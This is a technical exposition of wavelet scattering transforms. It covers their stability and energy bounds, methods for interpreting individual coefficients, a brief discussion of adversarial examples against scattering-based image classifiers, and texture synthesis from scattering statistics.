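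The features become fully shift invariant in the limit as J goes to infinity. In this limit, the form of the bound with the logarithm stays finite for a fixed number of layers. Mallat notes that the logarithm can be replaced by J. Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, quote this second form and correctly observe that it goes to infinity with J. In the version for infinitely many orders, a sum over all layers replaces m‖x‖, and this sum may itself grow with J. In either case, an upper bound that diverges no longer guarantees stability, but it doesn't show that the features become unstable.

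Some invariants avoid the limit by integrating over the whole signal instead of a window. *On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) proves that such fully shift-invariant features can be stable under smooth warps. The result holds when size is measured by adding up the q-th powers of the values, with q above 1 and at most 2. For q = 1, the paper leaves the general case open, though stability is expected to fail.

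### Other filters, non-linearities and pooling

Mallat's theorems apply to wavelets and the modulus. Wiatowski and Bölcskei asked how much of the theory holds for the networks that engineers train. They allow almost any filters, including Gabor filters, curvelets (elongated filters suited to curved edges) and learned filters. The non-linearity can be the modulus, the rectified linear unit or a smooth S-shaped function. Their theory also covers pooling between layers by averaging neighbouring values or keeping only some of them, but not by taking the maximum. All these choices can differ from layer to layer.

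The main condition is that no layer enlarges distances. If B is the largest factor by which the filters can increase energy, and L and R are the largest factors by which the non-linearity and the pooling can increase distances, then neither B nor B·L²·R² may exceed 1. Any filter bank with a finite B can meet this condition once its filters are scaled down enough. The theory is therefore very general, but the condition is weak, because shrinking the filters also shrinks the distances between classes.

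In these networks, shift invariance comes from depth. If the pooling factors are S₁, S₂ and so on, a shift of the input by c changes the features of layer n by at most

2πK · |c| · ‖x‖ / (S₁ · S₂ · … · Sₙ),

where K depends on how smooth the output filters are. With a pooling factor of 2, a shift by 8 pixels becomes a shift by 4 after one layer, by 2 after two layers and by 1 after three. The output filter stays the same size while the signal beneath it shrinks, so it covers more and more of the original. Without pooling, the features keep following the input at any depth. That can be useful: a program that locates the eyes and mouth in a photograph needs to know where they are. The theorem treats subsampling as the shrinking of a continuous signal. It does not model aliasing, the effect by which high frequencies masquerade as low ones when a computer drops samples.

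The deformation bound changes more than the shift bound. It applies to band-limited signals, which contain no frequencies above some limit R:

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · R · max|τ| · ‖x‖.

Here Φ is the whole feature extractor. The full theorem also covers a second kind of distortion, which changes the signal's phase from place to place. The proof has two steps. First, a signal without high frequencies varies slowly, so moving its parts a small distance changes it only a little. Second, Φ is non-expansive, so its features cannot change more than the signal did. Wiatowski and Bölcskei state that the second step works for every non-expansive map. These maps include the one that returns the input unchanged, so the bound is not evidence that a network handles warps better than raw pixels do.

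| | Mallat | Wiatowski and Bölcskei |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Wavelets | Almost any, including learned ones |
| Shift invariance grows with | The averaging window | Depth, if the network pools |
| A warp counts as large when | Its slope is large | Its displacement is large compared with the finest detail in the signal |
| Signals covered | All of finite energy, for a fixed number of layers | Band-limited |
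| Stability comes from | The wavelets | The smoothness of the signal |

The two bounds differ most clearly when the whole image moves by ten pixels. The slope of the displacement is then zero, so Mallat's bound keeps only the small term that shrinks as the window grows. Wiatowski and Bölcskei's bound depends on the full ten-pixel displacement and is large if the image has fine detail. They acknowledge that their bound is effectively void for signals with a large bandwidth, and that many natural images have a large or unlimited bandwidth because of their sharp edges. Related results cover "cartoon functions", which are smooth regions separated by sharp edges, but the stability in those results also comes from the signals.

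Wiatowski and Bölcskei defend their approach by arguing that it is easy to tell whether a signal is band-limited. Mallat's theorem for infinitely many orders instead requires a certain sum over all layers to be finite, which is hard to verify analytically. This difficulty matters less for the networks people use, which stop after two or three orders.

### How rough a warp can be

Mallat's bound requires the warp to have a second derivative. Nicola and Trapasso (2022), in *Stability of the Scattering Transform for Deformations with Minimal Regularity*, asked how much of this smoothness is necessary. They measure smoothness by a number α, where α = 1 means roughly that the displacement has a limited slope and α = 2 that it also has a limited second derivative. They prove that the scattering transform is stable for every α above 1. Their bound resembles Mallat's, but replaces the second derivative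 with a weaker measure of how quickly the slope varies.

Below 1, stability can fail. In their counterexample, a signal and a warp are repeatedly squeezed to half their width. The displacement halves each time, but its slope stays the same, and the distance between the features before and after the warp never falls below a fixed positive value. A warp with a steep slope can push some of a signal's energy into a distant frequency band, and this shows up in the features because the network preserves energy. A warp can therefore be harmful even if no point moves by more than a thousandth of a pixel, provided that the signal has detail that fine.

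The borderline case, in which only the slope is limited, is still open. Nicola and Trapasso come close to settling it for band-limited signals in one dimension. Their bound has an extra factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of the bandwidth.

### How the energy spreads over the orders

Stable features would be useless if they missed most of the signal. At each layer, the energy of the input equals the energy of the features computed so far plus the energy passed to the next layer. Mallat proved that, for wavelets satisfying a technical condition, the energy passed on goes to zero with depth, so ‖Sx‖ = ‖x‖ when all orders are included. This happens because each modulus moves energy to lower frequencies, until the averaging filter captures it. Mallat verified the condition numerically for a spline wavelet in one dimension.

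Bruna and Mallat measured how quickly this happens in photographs from Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. They set the mean of each image to zero and followed only the usual paths, from smaller to larger wavelets. These are some of their results, as percentages of the image's energy:

| Window width | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Orders 0–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
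| 2 pixels (J = 1) | 95.1 | 4.86 | – | – | 99.96 |
| 8 pixels (J = 3) | 76.29 | 21.92 | 1.54 | 0.02 | 99.78 |
| 32 pixels (J = 5) | 44.6 | 45.26 | 8.9 | 0.61 | 99.37 |
| 128 pixels (J = 7) | 0 | 73.37 | 21.98 | 3.56 | 98.91 |

Orders zero to three together hold at least about 99% of the energy at every window width. Bruna and Mallat write that the energy is below 1% from order three onwards, but their own figures for the two widest windows are 1.54% and 3.56%. Stopping at order two, as most implementations do, loses almost none of the energy with an 8-pixel window but almost 5% with a 128-pixel window.

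The amount of energy that reaches the higher orders also depends on the image. If one wavelet response has modulus (4, 0, 0, 0) and another has modulus (2, 2, 2, 2), both have energy 16. Replacing each value with the average turns the first into (1, 1, 1, 1), which has energy 4, and leaves the second unchanged. So 12 of the 16 units go on to the next layer in the first case and none in the second. Images with a few isolated edges have responses like the first, and their second-order coefficients are larger than those of uniform textures.

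The proved rates are much more cautious than these measurements. Wiatowski, Grohs and Bölcskei (2017), in *Energy Propagation in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that in networks with the modulus and no pooling, under mild conditions on the filters, the remaining energy falls at least as fast as some inverse power of the depth. For broad families of wavelets, it falls by at least a factor of 5/3 per layer. From this they calculate that 8 layers are enough to capture 95% of the energy of a band-limited signal. With the widest window, orders zero to two already captured that much of the energy in the Caltech-101 images.

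The guarantee depends on the signal being reasonably smooth. Führ and Getter (2024), in *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow*, proved that no rate of decay holds for all signals of finite energy when the filters are wavelets. For any proposed rate, signals that violate it lie arbitrarily close to every other signal. With Gabor filters, the decay is exponential for every signal. The difference is that Gabor filters all have the same bandwidth, whereas wavelet bands widen without limit as the frequency increases. Führ and Getter build their signals with slow energy decay by adding infinitely many pieces at widely separated frequencies.

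They also show that, for a similarly dense set of signals, the sum over layers in Mallat's theorem for infinitely many orders is infinite, so the theorem does not apply to those signals and is less general than it may seem. This limitation matters less for digital data, because the sampling rate of a recording limits its highest frequency, and Führ and Getter prove fast decay when the high frequencies are weak enough.

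### Limits on movement do not keep classes apart

The map that returns zero for every input satisfies all the bounds on noise, shifts and warps. Energy conservation rules this map out because it allows only the zero signal to have all-zero features. Wiatowski and colleagues explain that this matters for classification because, if a signal's features are all zero, a linear classifier's weights cannot affect how it classifies that signal. Energy conservation does not guarantee, however, that different signals have different features.

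A photograph and its negative are a simple example. Reversing the sign of an image reverses the sign of every wavelet response, but the modulus removes the sign, so all coefficients from order one upwards are identical and only the local averages of order zero differ. In the Caltech-101 table, order zero has 76% of the energy with an 8-pixel window, so the two pictures are still easy to tell apart. With the 128-pixel window, order zero has none of the energy and the two pictures have exactly the same features, although ‖Sx‖ is as large as with the 8-pixel window.

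Mallat also proved that the distance between the features of any two signals never increases when J increases. This is usually welcome for two photographs of the same cat, but it can also bring the features of a cat and a dog closer together. The theory for general filters gives even less protection against losing the differences between classes. Wiatowski and Bölcskei note that their theorems remain true if the filters miss some frequencies entirely, and such filters can discard the information that separates the classes. Only labelled examples can show whether a given window leaves enough distance between classes.

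The bounds do not give the coefficients a meaning either. If we multiply the feature vector at each position by a fixed rotation matrix, each new feature is a mixture of many paths. Rotations preserve distances, so every bound in this section still holds with the same constants. But nobody could describe a new feature as the strength of a 5 Hz fluctuation in the band around 100 Hz, because that description depends on the feature coming from a single path.

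### Fooling a classifier that uses stable features

Non-expansive features do not protect a classifier from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong decision. The simple classifier from the beginning shows why. It multiplies the average of |x[n] − x[n−1]| by 5, subtracts 2, and reports a change in the signal if the result is positive. The flat signal 4 4 4 4 4 4 scores −2. Adding a ripple of a quarter of a unit gives 4.25 3.75 4.25 3.75 4.25 3.75. Neighbouring values now differ by 0.5, so the score is 5 × 0.5 − 2 = 0.5 and the classifier reports a change. The feature moved by 0.5, the most that its stability bound allows, and the classifier multiplied that movement by 5.

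For scattering features and a linear classifier with weights w, the score can change by at most ‖w‖ times the size of the disturbance. This guarantees that sufficiently small disturbances are harmless, but size is measured over the whole image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and changing each by only 0.01 produces a disturbance of size 3.9. That can be enough to change the classification if the weights are large or the original score was close to zero. The deformation bound does not apply here, because the attacker adds a pattern to the image and does not warp it.

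Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) tried this on ImageNet in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, using a scattering network followed by a linear classifier. They chose a wrong class and worked out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would favour it. They then changed every pixel by the same small amount in its favourable direction and looked for the smallest amount that changed the label. In the example they show, the two labels are "tiger cat" and "magnetic compass".

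One example proves that such images exist, but not how common they are, and Oyallon and colleagues give no success rate. The classifier was also weak, misclassifying most ImageNet images even without an attack. They are still right to conclude that non-expansive features are not enough for robustness when only a linear classifier follows them. They suggest that a non-linear classifier designed to withstand such disturbances might do better. Robustness would then depend on the trained part of the system rather than the fixed part.

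## What input pattern does each scattering coefficient respond to?

Every scattering coefficient has an exact formula, and there are bounds on how much it can change when the input is noisy, shifted or warped. But the formula and bounds leave open what in a sound or photograph makes a particular coefficient large. To find out, one can read the coefficient's path, differentiate the coefficient with respect to the input, run the network backwards from it, or search for the input that maximises it. For some wavelets, one can also expand the formula into simpler terms.

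### Reading the path

Researchers disagree about how much a path reveals. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024), a study of systems that detect rooftop solar panels in aerial images, argues that because the filters are fixed, we know precisely what information they extract and can match each feature to a scale, a location and an orientation. In *Explainable and Class-Revealing Signal Feature Extraction via Scattering Transform*, however, Saito and Weber (2025) point out that the path is the only explicit information about a coefficient, and that its meaning in the original signal has remained elusive.

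Both are right, because a path fully describes an operation but only partly describes the inputs that give a large result. We can still tell from the labels that some coefficients will be almost zero for any sound, even on paths whose second frequency is lower than the first. Andén and Mallat show that the strength of a band cannot fluctuate at frequencies much higher than the band's width. With eight wavelets per octave, the band around 1,000 Hz is about 125 Hz wide, so the coefficient for the path (1,000 Hz, 500 Hz) is almost zero.

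The labels do not show how the parts of a signal fit together. Bruna and Mallat show two very different images, one made of smooth regions and the other a uniform texture, that have the same first-order coefficients when the averaging window is as large as the image. The images have different second-order coefficients, but those also omit some information about how the parts are arranged. The tremolo and the pair of steady tones described earlier had nearly the same values on both paths.

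The meaning of a label also depends on the wavelet's shape. Weber computed the coefficients of a sine wave of about 9 Hz with two sudden jumps added, using both the complex Morlet wavelet and the Mexican hat, a real wavelet shaped like the second derivative of a bell curve. With the Mexican hat, the largest second-order coefficients were near a first frequency of 9.5 Hz and a second frequency of 21.8 Hz. The loudness of the 9 Hz content is constant, but reading this path as an envelope would suggest that it rises and falls about 22 times per second. These coefficients are probably large because the modulus of a real wavelet's response pulses at twice the frequency of the wave, here about 18 times per second.

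### The gradient

A coefficient's gradient lists how fast the coefficient changes with each input sample. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the input raises the coefficient more than any other change of the same size.

In a wavelet transform without the modulus, the output at one position is a sum of input samples, each multiplied by one value of the wavelet. The derivative of the output with respect to a sample is that value, so the gradient is the wavelet itself, moved to the output position, and is the same for every input.

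The modulus changes this. For a first-order coefficient at output position m with a real wavelet, the derivative with respect to sample j is

∂S/∂x[j] = Σₙ φ[m − n] · sgn((x ∗ ψ)[n]) · ψ[n − j],

where sgn is +1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. Every position n contributes a copy of the wavelet, reversed in time. The window φ sets the size of the copy, and the sign of the wavelet response at n determines whether the copy is upright or upside down. The input enters only through these signs.

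The simple feature from the beginning, the average of |x[n] − x[n−1]|, shows the effect:

| Signal | Filter output | Gradient | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step: 2 2 2 6 6 6 | 0 0 4 0 0 | 0 0 −0.2 0.2 0 0 | 0.8 |
| Bump: 2 2 6 6 2 2 | 0 4 0 −4 0 | 0 −0.2 0.2 0.2 −0.2 0 | 1.6 |
| Ramp: 2 3 4 5 6 6 | 1 1 1 1 0 | −0.2 0 0 0 0.2 0 | 0.8 |
| Flat: 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

The quickest way to raise the feature is to make the jump higher for the step, and to raise the top and lower the sides for the bump. Multiplying each signal value by its gradient entry and adding the products gives the feature's exact value, for example −0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 0.8 for the step. This works for all scattering coefficients of order one and above, because doubling the input doubles the coefficient. The gradient is therefore an exact linear filter for the coefficient, but only at that input.

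The gradient is misleading for the flat signal. The absolute value has no derivative at zero, so the entries in the last row are zero only by convention, even though any ripple would raise the feature. Close to such a point, the gradient can also reverse between two almost identical signals. It is (−0.5, 1, −0.5) for the three-sample signal 4, 4.01, 4 and (0.5, −1, 0.5) for 4, 3.99, 4.

Complex wavelets have a similar problem. The derivative of the modulus at a complex number z is its phase factor z/|z|, as *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) notes when deriving how to train the wavelet parameters. This factor replaces the sign, and it can rotate quickly when z passes close to zero.

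Weber computed gradients for a network with Mexican hat wavelets at five signals: a single spike, a rectangular pulse, a series of bumps, a pure tone of 31.25 Hz and white noise. At order zero, the gradient is the averaging window for every signal. At order one, it depended on the signal:

- At the spike, the gradient was the original wavelet for frequencies up to about 3 Hz. At higher frequencies, fainter copies appeared around it, because the averaging window is then wide enough to hold several.
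- At the pure tone, the gradient was almost zero for wavelets tuned to other frequencies. For the rest, it was a wave at the tone's own frequency that faded out with the averaging window.
- At the bumps, wavelets above about 10 Hz produced a small copy of themselves at every peak. The size of a copy depended on its distance from the output position and not on the height of the peak, as one would expect if only the sign of the response matters.

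The second-order gradients had more in common. For the path with first frequency about 100 Hz and second frequency 1.1 Hz, the gradients at the spike, pulse, tone and noise were all fast oscillations under an envelope with three lobes, the largest in the middle. The envelope looks roughly like the Mexican hat with its negative parts flipped upwards, and it narrowed as the second frequency increased. The most effective way to raise such a coefficient is therefore to add fast oscillations whose strength follows the shape of the second wavelet. Weber could not find a similar interpretation for paths whose second frequency is higher than the first.

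These results apply to coefficients that have not been rescaled. Before classification, Weber divides the coefficients of each order by their overall size, which makes each coefficient depend on all the others of that order. Raising a sample far from the spike then lowers the rescaled order-zero coefficient at the spike, although it does not lower the original coefficient.

### Running the network backwards

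Cotter and Kingsbury looked at the patterns in real photographs that activate each channel of the 243-channel image network described earlier. They adapted a technique that Zeiler and Fergus developed for trained convolutional networks.

First they ran all the validation images of ImageNet through the network and recorded the nine that activated each channel most. They then processed each of these images again, set every output except one value in the chosen channel to zero, and reversed the network's steps:

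1. Enlarge the remaining output to the size of the map before averaging, and smooth it with the mirrored averaging filter.
2. Multiply the result by the phases that the modulus had discarded, which the program saved on the way forward.
3. Apply the inverse wavelet transform, which gives an estimate of the previous layer's map.
4. For a second-order coefficient, repeat the last two steps to get back to the pixels.

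The goal is to show the part of the photograph that caused the large value, without reconstructing the whole image.

The first-order pictures show edges along the wavelet's orientation, much like the filters in the first layer of a trained network. Many second-order pictures also look like edges, especially when both wavelets have the same orientation. Others show rippled edges or checkerboards. One checkerboard came from a channel with wavelets oriented at 15° and 105°. The first wavelet responds to stripes in one direction, and the second responds when the strength of those stripes rises and falls in the perpendicular direction, which breaks the stripes into patches.

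Cotter and Kingsbury made the same kind of pictures for the second layer of VGG, a trained network, and found corners, crosses and curves as well as edges. They suggest that scattering networks are less accurate than trained ones because ripples and checkerboards are less useful for telling objects apart. The pictures do not test this explanation. Cotter's later thesis, *Uses of Complex Wavelets in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, says more cautiously that the scattering network may not be sensitive to the most appropriate shapes for natural images.

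The saved phases are the main difficulty in interpreting these pictures. Cotter and Kingsbury show that a complex filter responds equally strongly to two shapes that have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel. For an ordinary wavelet, one is a cosine ripple, which has a bright line in the middle, and the other is a sine ripple, which has a dark-to-bright edge there. The back-projected picture shows a line or an edge depending on the phases of the photograph, which are not part of the coefficient. Each picture therefore shows one of many patterns that would have produced the same coefficient.

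A picture back-projected from a single coefficient is also approximately the gradient of that coefficient at the input photograph, multiplied by the coefficient's value. Lostanlen and Hecker (2019), in *The Shape of RemiXXXes to Come*, derive the gradient of a scattering network for sound. To compute it, they smooth with the averaging window, multiply by the phases, filter with the wavelets again and repeat these steps for the previous layer. Cotter and Kingsbury's back-projection uses the same operations, apart from differences in the filters and the enlargement step.

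Cotter and Kingsbury also used back-projection to design new features. They combined the responses of four neighbouring orientations, with complex weights 1, i, i and 1, before taking the modulus. The resulting pictures resemble corners. Filters that also combined neighbouring positions produced curves and a ring. They do not report whether these shapes improve classification.

### Searching for the best input

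The gradient and back-projection both start from a signal that someone has chosen. Weber wanted to find the best input for a coefficient without such a starting point. An exact inverse is impossible, because many lists of numbers are not the scattering coefficients of any signal. For example, no signal has a negative first-order coefficient. Weber therefore searches for the signal x that minimises

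μ‖x‖² − S(x),

where S(x) is the chosen coefficient and μ is a small positive number. He calls this pseudo-inversion. Without the first term there would be no solution, since doubling the signal always doubles the coefficient.

Weber found no principled way to choose μ and used 0.00001 because it gave signals with values around 1. For a single coefficient, the choice affects only the size of the solution. If a pattern u of size 1 is multiplied by c, the objective becomes μc² − c·S(u), which is smallest at c = S(u)/2μ, where it equals −S(u)²/4μ. The best pattern is therefore the one with the largest S(u), whatever the value of μ.

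The average of |x[n] − x[n−1]| over six samples responds most strongly to the zigzag −1, 2, −2, 2, −2, 1 or its negative. Scaled to size 1, the zigzag gives a feature value of 0.85, whereas a step centred on zero and scaled the same way gives 0.16. The zigzag's value is higher because every pair of neighbours contributes. The feature therefore responds more strongly to a zigzag than to a single jump, even though one might describe it as a jump detector. The zigzag resembles the ripple that caused the simple classifier's earlier error.

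#### Why following the gradient failed

Weber tried several standard optimisation methods that use exact or approximate gradients, but none finished in a reasonable time. He suspects the sign changes are responsible. The solutions oscillate rapidly, so they cross zero at many points, and each step flips the sign at a different sample. The method then has to search through combinations of signs, and often gets stuck. Even with the two-number filter, each pair of neighbouring samples can rise or fall, so six samples allow 32 combinations and 128 samples allow 2¹²⁷.

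Some uses of scattering gradients do not have this problem. Lostanlen and Hecker follow the gradient for 50 steps to make noise sound like a given recording, but they match many coefficients at once and need only a similar-sounding result.

#### Differential evolution

Weber instead used differential evolution, which needs only the value of the objective. It keeps a population of candidate signals and updates each one as follows:

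1. Choose three other candidates A, B and C at random and compute A + F·(B − C), where F is a number that sets the step size.
2. Make a new candidate by taking some coordinates from this mixture and the rest from the old candidate.
3. Keep the new candidate if it has a better objective value, and otherwise keep the old one.

He adapted the method in three ways. Mixing signals sample by sample tends to produce jagged results, so he represented each candidate by the strengths of its frequencies and mixed those. He started with candidates made of random noise with weaker high frequencies, because excess high-frequency noise takes a long time to disappear. Every four minutes, about the time needed to solve for one second-order coefficient, he added fresh noise to the worst fifth of the candidates to help the search escape poor solutions.

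As a check, Weber applied the method to a plain wavelet transform, where the correct answer is the wavelet itself, and recovered it almost exactly. He also tried to maximise one wavelet output while keeping all the others small. This distorted the result, because neighbouring filters overlap, so a signal that activates one must also activate its neighbours. Even the undistorted solution for a target of 48 Hz gave some larger outputs at 57 Hz, because of how Weber scaled the filters. The input that maximises one coefficient can therefore produce larger values in other coefficients.

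#### What the search found

At order zero, the best input was the averaging window, as expected. At order one, it was the wavelet itself for low frequencies. For high frequencies, the solution contained many overlapping copies of the wavelet, which together looked like a steady wave that fades in and out. They differ because the response is averaged over the window, and a single short wavelet produces a response in only part of it, while a longer wave produces one throughout. The sign of the solution was arbitrary, and with Morlet wavelets so was the exact position of the crests.

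At order two, the results depended on the type of wavelet. With Morlet wavelets, first frequencies of 203 to 238 Hz and second frequencies of 24 to 51 Hz gave roughly three bursts of oscillation. Increasing the first frequency sped up the oscillation inside each burst, and increasing the second moved the bursts closer together. This matches the reading of the path as a fast wave with a slower envelope.

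But when the second frequency was above about 70 Hz, the solutions also contained frequencies well above and below the first frequency. This is probably partly because a wave with a varying envelope always contains other frequencies. The 100 Hz tremolo contained tones at 95 and 105 Hz, and a faster tremolo would move them further from 100 Hz.

With the first derivative of a bell curve as the wavelet, the solutions were lopsided, with most of the activity on the left and almost none on the right. This wavelet has one positive and one negative half. The second layer receives only moduli, which are never negative, so activity under the negative half can only reduce a positive response. The response is therefore strongest when the signal is active under one half and inactive under the other. For the Mexican hat, the solutions looked more like the Morlet bursts, though often with fainter bursts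 at the sides.

Differential evolution cannot prove that it has found the best possible signal, so these patterns are the best that Weber's searches found. When Saito and Weber later applied a similar search to whole classifiers, they had to add penalties favouring smooth signals with few non-zero values to make the search converge. They note that the penalties also make the results easier to interpret, so some of the simplicity of such a pattern may come from the penalties rather than the features. They also report that another gradient-free method gave similar results about ten times faster in preliminary tests.

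### Expanding the formula for real wavelets

Filtering with many real wavelets amounts to smoothing a signal and then differentiating it. A wavelet that gives zero for constants but not for straight lines takes a smoothed first derivative. One that also gives zero for straight lines but not for parabolas takes a smoothed second derivative, and so on. The filter (1, −1) is a crude example of the first kind, and the Mexican hat is an example of the second.

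Weber uses this to rewrite the second-order coefficients. Let g be the response of the first wavelet. The next wavelet smooths and differentiates |g|, so everything depends on the derivatives of |g|. If the second wavelet takes one derivative, the result before smoothing is

|g|′ = sgn(g) · g′.

If the first wavelet also takes one derivative, then g is the slope of the smoothed signal and g′ is its curvature. The second layer therefore measures curvature, but reverses its sign wherever the signal is falling. The bump makes this easy to check:

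| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Signal | 2 2 6 6 2 2 |
| Slope g | 0 4 0 −4 0 |
| Change in slope | 4 −4 −4 4 |
| Sign of the nearby slope | + + − − |
| Product of the last two rows | 4 −4 4 −4 |
| Change in the modulus of g | 4 −4 4 −4 |

The last two rows are equal, as the formula predicts. The formula also fits the lopsided solutions from the search, since Weber interprets them as signals with a large second derivative where the first derivative stays positive.

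If the second wavelet takes two derivatives, another term appears:

|g|″ = sgn(g) · g″ + 2δ(g) · (g′)².

Here δ(g) stands for an infinitely narrow spike at every point where g crosses zero. At such a point, |g| has a V-shaped corner where its slope jumps from −|g′| to +|g′|, and this jump of 2|g′| is the total size of the spike. (Weber's main formula omits the factor 2, but his appendix includes it in the derivative of the sign function.) The second wavelet then smooths the spikes, so they contribute in a small region around each zero crossing.

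The location of these crossings depends on the first wavelet. If that wavelet takes one derivative, g is zero at the peaks and troughs of the smoothed signal, and the new term is large where they are sharp. If it takes two, as the Mexican hat does, g is zero where the slope of the smoothed signal is steepest or shallowest, which includes the middle of every edge. Weber notes that this resembles older methods for finding edges and other irregular points in signals.

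The number of terms then increases quickly. A second wavelet that takes 3, 4, 5 or 10 derivatives gives 3, 5, 7 or 42 terms, respectively, before simplification. Away from the zero crossings of g, only one term remains, the highest derivative multiplied by the sign of g. Near a crossing, the value depends on a complicated mixture of several derivatives, and any of them can dominate if the signal is irregular there.

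The expansion is exact and does not depend on a choice of example or search method. But it does not apply to Morlet wavelets, which are complex, and the network still takes another modulus and average afterwards. The expansion also gives the response to a given signal but does not directly produce the signal with the largest response.

### How well the methods agree

| Method | What it depends on | Second-order result | Main weakness |
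|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Only the filters | A fluctuation at one rate within one band | Misleading for some real wavelets |
| Gradient | One chosen signal | Fast oscillations under an envelope shaped like the second wavelet | Can reverse after a tiny change in the signal |
| Back-projection | The nine strongest photographs for each channel | Edges, ripples and checkerboards | Uses phases that the coefficient does not contain |
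| Pseudo-inversion | A random search | Bursts for Morlet wavelets, lopsided patterns for first derivatives | May miss the best signal |
| Derivative expansion | Only the filters, which must be real | Higher derivatives with signs set by a lower one | Too many terms for wavelets that take several derivatives |

When a path's second frequency is lower than its first, most of the evidence suggests that the first wavelet determines the input pattern's fast oscillation and the second determines how the strength of that oscillation varies. The ripples and checkerboards are two-dimensional versions of this pattern.

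The methods are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Back-projection is nearly a gradient. Pseudo-inversion is also tied to the gradient, because at a smooth minimum of μ‖x‖² − S(x) the gradient of S equals 2μx, so the best input has exactly the same shape as the gradient of S at that input. The tremolo calculation provides separate support, because it follows the signal through the network without differentiating or searching. Weber describes interpreting the coefficients as a somewhat subjective process.

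The two methods also differ in which inputs they can find. Pseudo-inversion finds the most effective input of a given size, even if nothing like it occurs in the data. Back-projection uses only patterns that occur in photographs, so a channel's pictures could change if the collection contained only medical scans, for example. With either method, a large coefficient does not prove that its best input was present, because a stronger signal with a less suitable shape can give the same value.

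## What do scattering coefficients say about a whole texture or physical field?

Scattering coefficients are easier to interpret for textures, which are images that have the same character everywhere, such as a photograph of sand or a map of ocean currents. The position of a particular grain of sand rarely matters, but scientists often want to know what kind of process produced the image, so they average each coefficient over the entire image and interpret the averages together.

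### Learning about a process from one image

The statistical reading treats the image as one sample from a random process. It assumes that the process is stationary, meaning its statistics are the same at every position, and ergodic, meaning the average over one large sample is close to the average over all possible samples.

Suppose a process sets each value of a signal to 0 or 4 by tossing a fair coin. Neighbours differ by 4 half of the time, so the expected value of |x[n] − x[n−1]| is 2. The average over 100 pairs of neighbours is typically off by about 0.2, and the average over 10,000 pairs by about 0.02. Now suppose the process first tosses another coin and produces a constant signal if it lands heads. The expected value is then 1, but every long sample gives either 0 or about 2. This process is stationary but not ergodic, so a single sample is not enough to estimate its statistics,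 however long it is.

The same reasoning applies to scattering coefficients. Zhang and colleagues point out that a coefficient is an unbiased estimate of its expected value if the averaging window sums to 1. If the texture is also ergodic, the estimate from a single large image is close to the true value. They connect this view with a hypothesis about human vision that goes back to Béla Julesz's work in 1962. In its later form, the hypothesis is that people cannot distinguish two textures if a certain list of functions has the same expected values for both.

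Physicists usually summarise a field by its power spectrum, which gives the energy at each frequency. First-order scattering coefficients contain similar information. But bright dots scattered at random have the same flat power spectrum whether they are sparse or dense. Cheng and Ménard computed the scattering energy for a range of dot densities. When the dots were dense, most of the energy was in the first order. As the dots became sparser, energy moved to the second and higher orders.

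The traditional way to go beyond the power spectrum is to multiply three or four frequency components. Cheng, Morel and colleagues (2023), in *Scattering Spectra Models for Physics*, explain why this works badly with few samples. For an image with sides of L pixels, the number of products grows as L⁴ for three components and L⁶ for four. When L = 256, L⁴ is already about 4.3 billion. Multiplication also exaggerates rare extremes. A value ten times the usual size counts 10,000 times as much in a fourth power, but only ten times as much in a modulus.

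### Generating new textures from the coefficients

One can see what a set of coefficients contains by generating new images that share it. Let x̄ be the original image and Φ(x) the list of coefficients of an image x. The method looks for an x that makes

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x̄)‖²

as small as possible. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes all the pixels in the direction that reduces this mismatch fastest. Each new noise image leads to a different result.

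*Multiscale Sparse Microcanonical Models* (Bruna and Mallat, 2018) bases its theory on the set of all signals whose coefficients lie within a small distance ε of the original signal's. The paper calls this a microcanonical set, by analogy with the set of all states with nearly the same energy in statistical physics. The ideal model picks every signal in the set with equal probability. This distribution has the highest possible entropy, so it assumes nothing about the signal beyond its coefficients.

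The coefficients must vary little between samples of the process, or typical samples will fall outside the set. They must also be detailed enough to keep the set small, or it will contain signals that the process would rarely produce. These requirements conflict because adding coefficients shrinks the set but makes it harder to estimate all of them from one image.

The simple filter (1, −1) illustrates how a second order shrinks the set. These three signals have the same mean and the same first-order average:

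| Signal | Mean | Order one | Order two | Order three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step: 2 2 2 6 6 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Wiggle: 4 5 4 3 4 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Staircase: 2 2 4 4 6 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |

If we match only the mean and the first order, a search that starts from noise will probably end at something like the wiggle, because many more irregular signals than clean steps have these values. Matching the second order as well rules out the wiggle, since every six-number signal with averages of 0.8 and 2 is flat except for either one jump of size 4 or two jumps whose sizes add up to 4. The step and the staircase still have the same coefficients up to order two, so the third order is needed to tell them apart.

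Choosing uniformly from the microcanonical set would take far too long for real images, so Bruna and Mallat use gradient descent. They prove that this method preserves some of the ideal model's symmetries, although it does not reach maximum entropy. For example, *Scale Dependencies and Self-Similar Models with Wavelet Scattering Spectra* (2022) notes that the generated signals have the same invariance to shifts as the coefficients. *Macrocanonical Models for Texture Synthesis* (2019) adds that many probability distributions can match the same statistics and that the randomness of the results comes from the starting noise. The look of a generated texture therefore depends partly on the search method.

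### What a convincing or failed synthesis proves

Cheng and Ménard generated four images from each of several kinds of statistics. The images that matched only the power spectrum lost all the visible shapes. Adding products of three frequency components helped, but the images still looked very different from the original. Images generated from second-order scattering coefficients closely resembled it, and the method also worked for images of ocean turbulence, the surface of the sun and the distribution of matter in the universe.

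A failed synthesis can prove more than a successful one, because if two images have the same coefficients but look different, the coefficients do not contain the difference. The coefficients must match closely, since a poor image may otherwise result from the search used to generate it. Cheng and Ménard warn that image quality also depends somewhat on the starting noise and on how one measures the mismatch.

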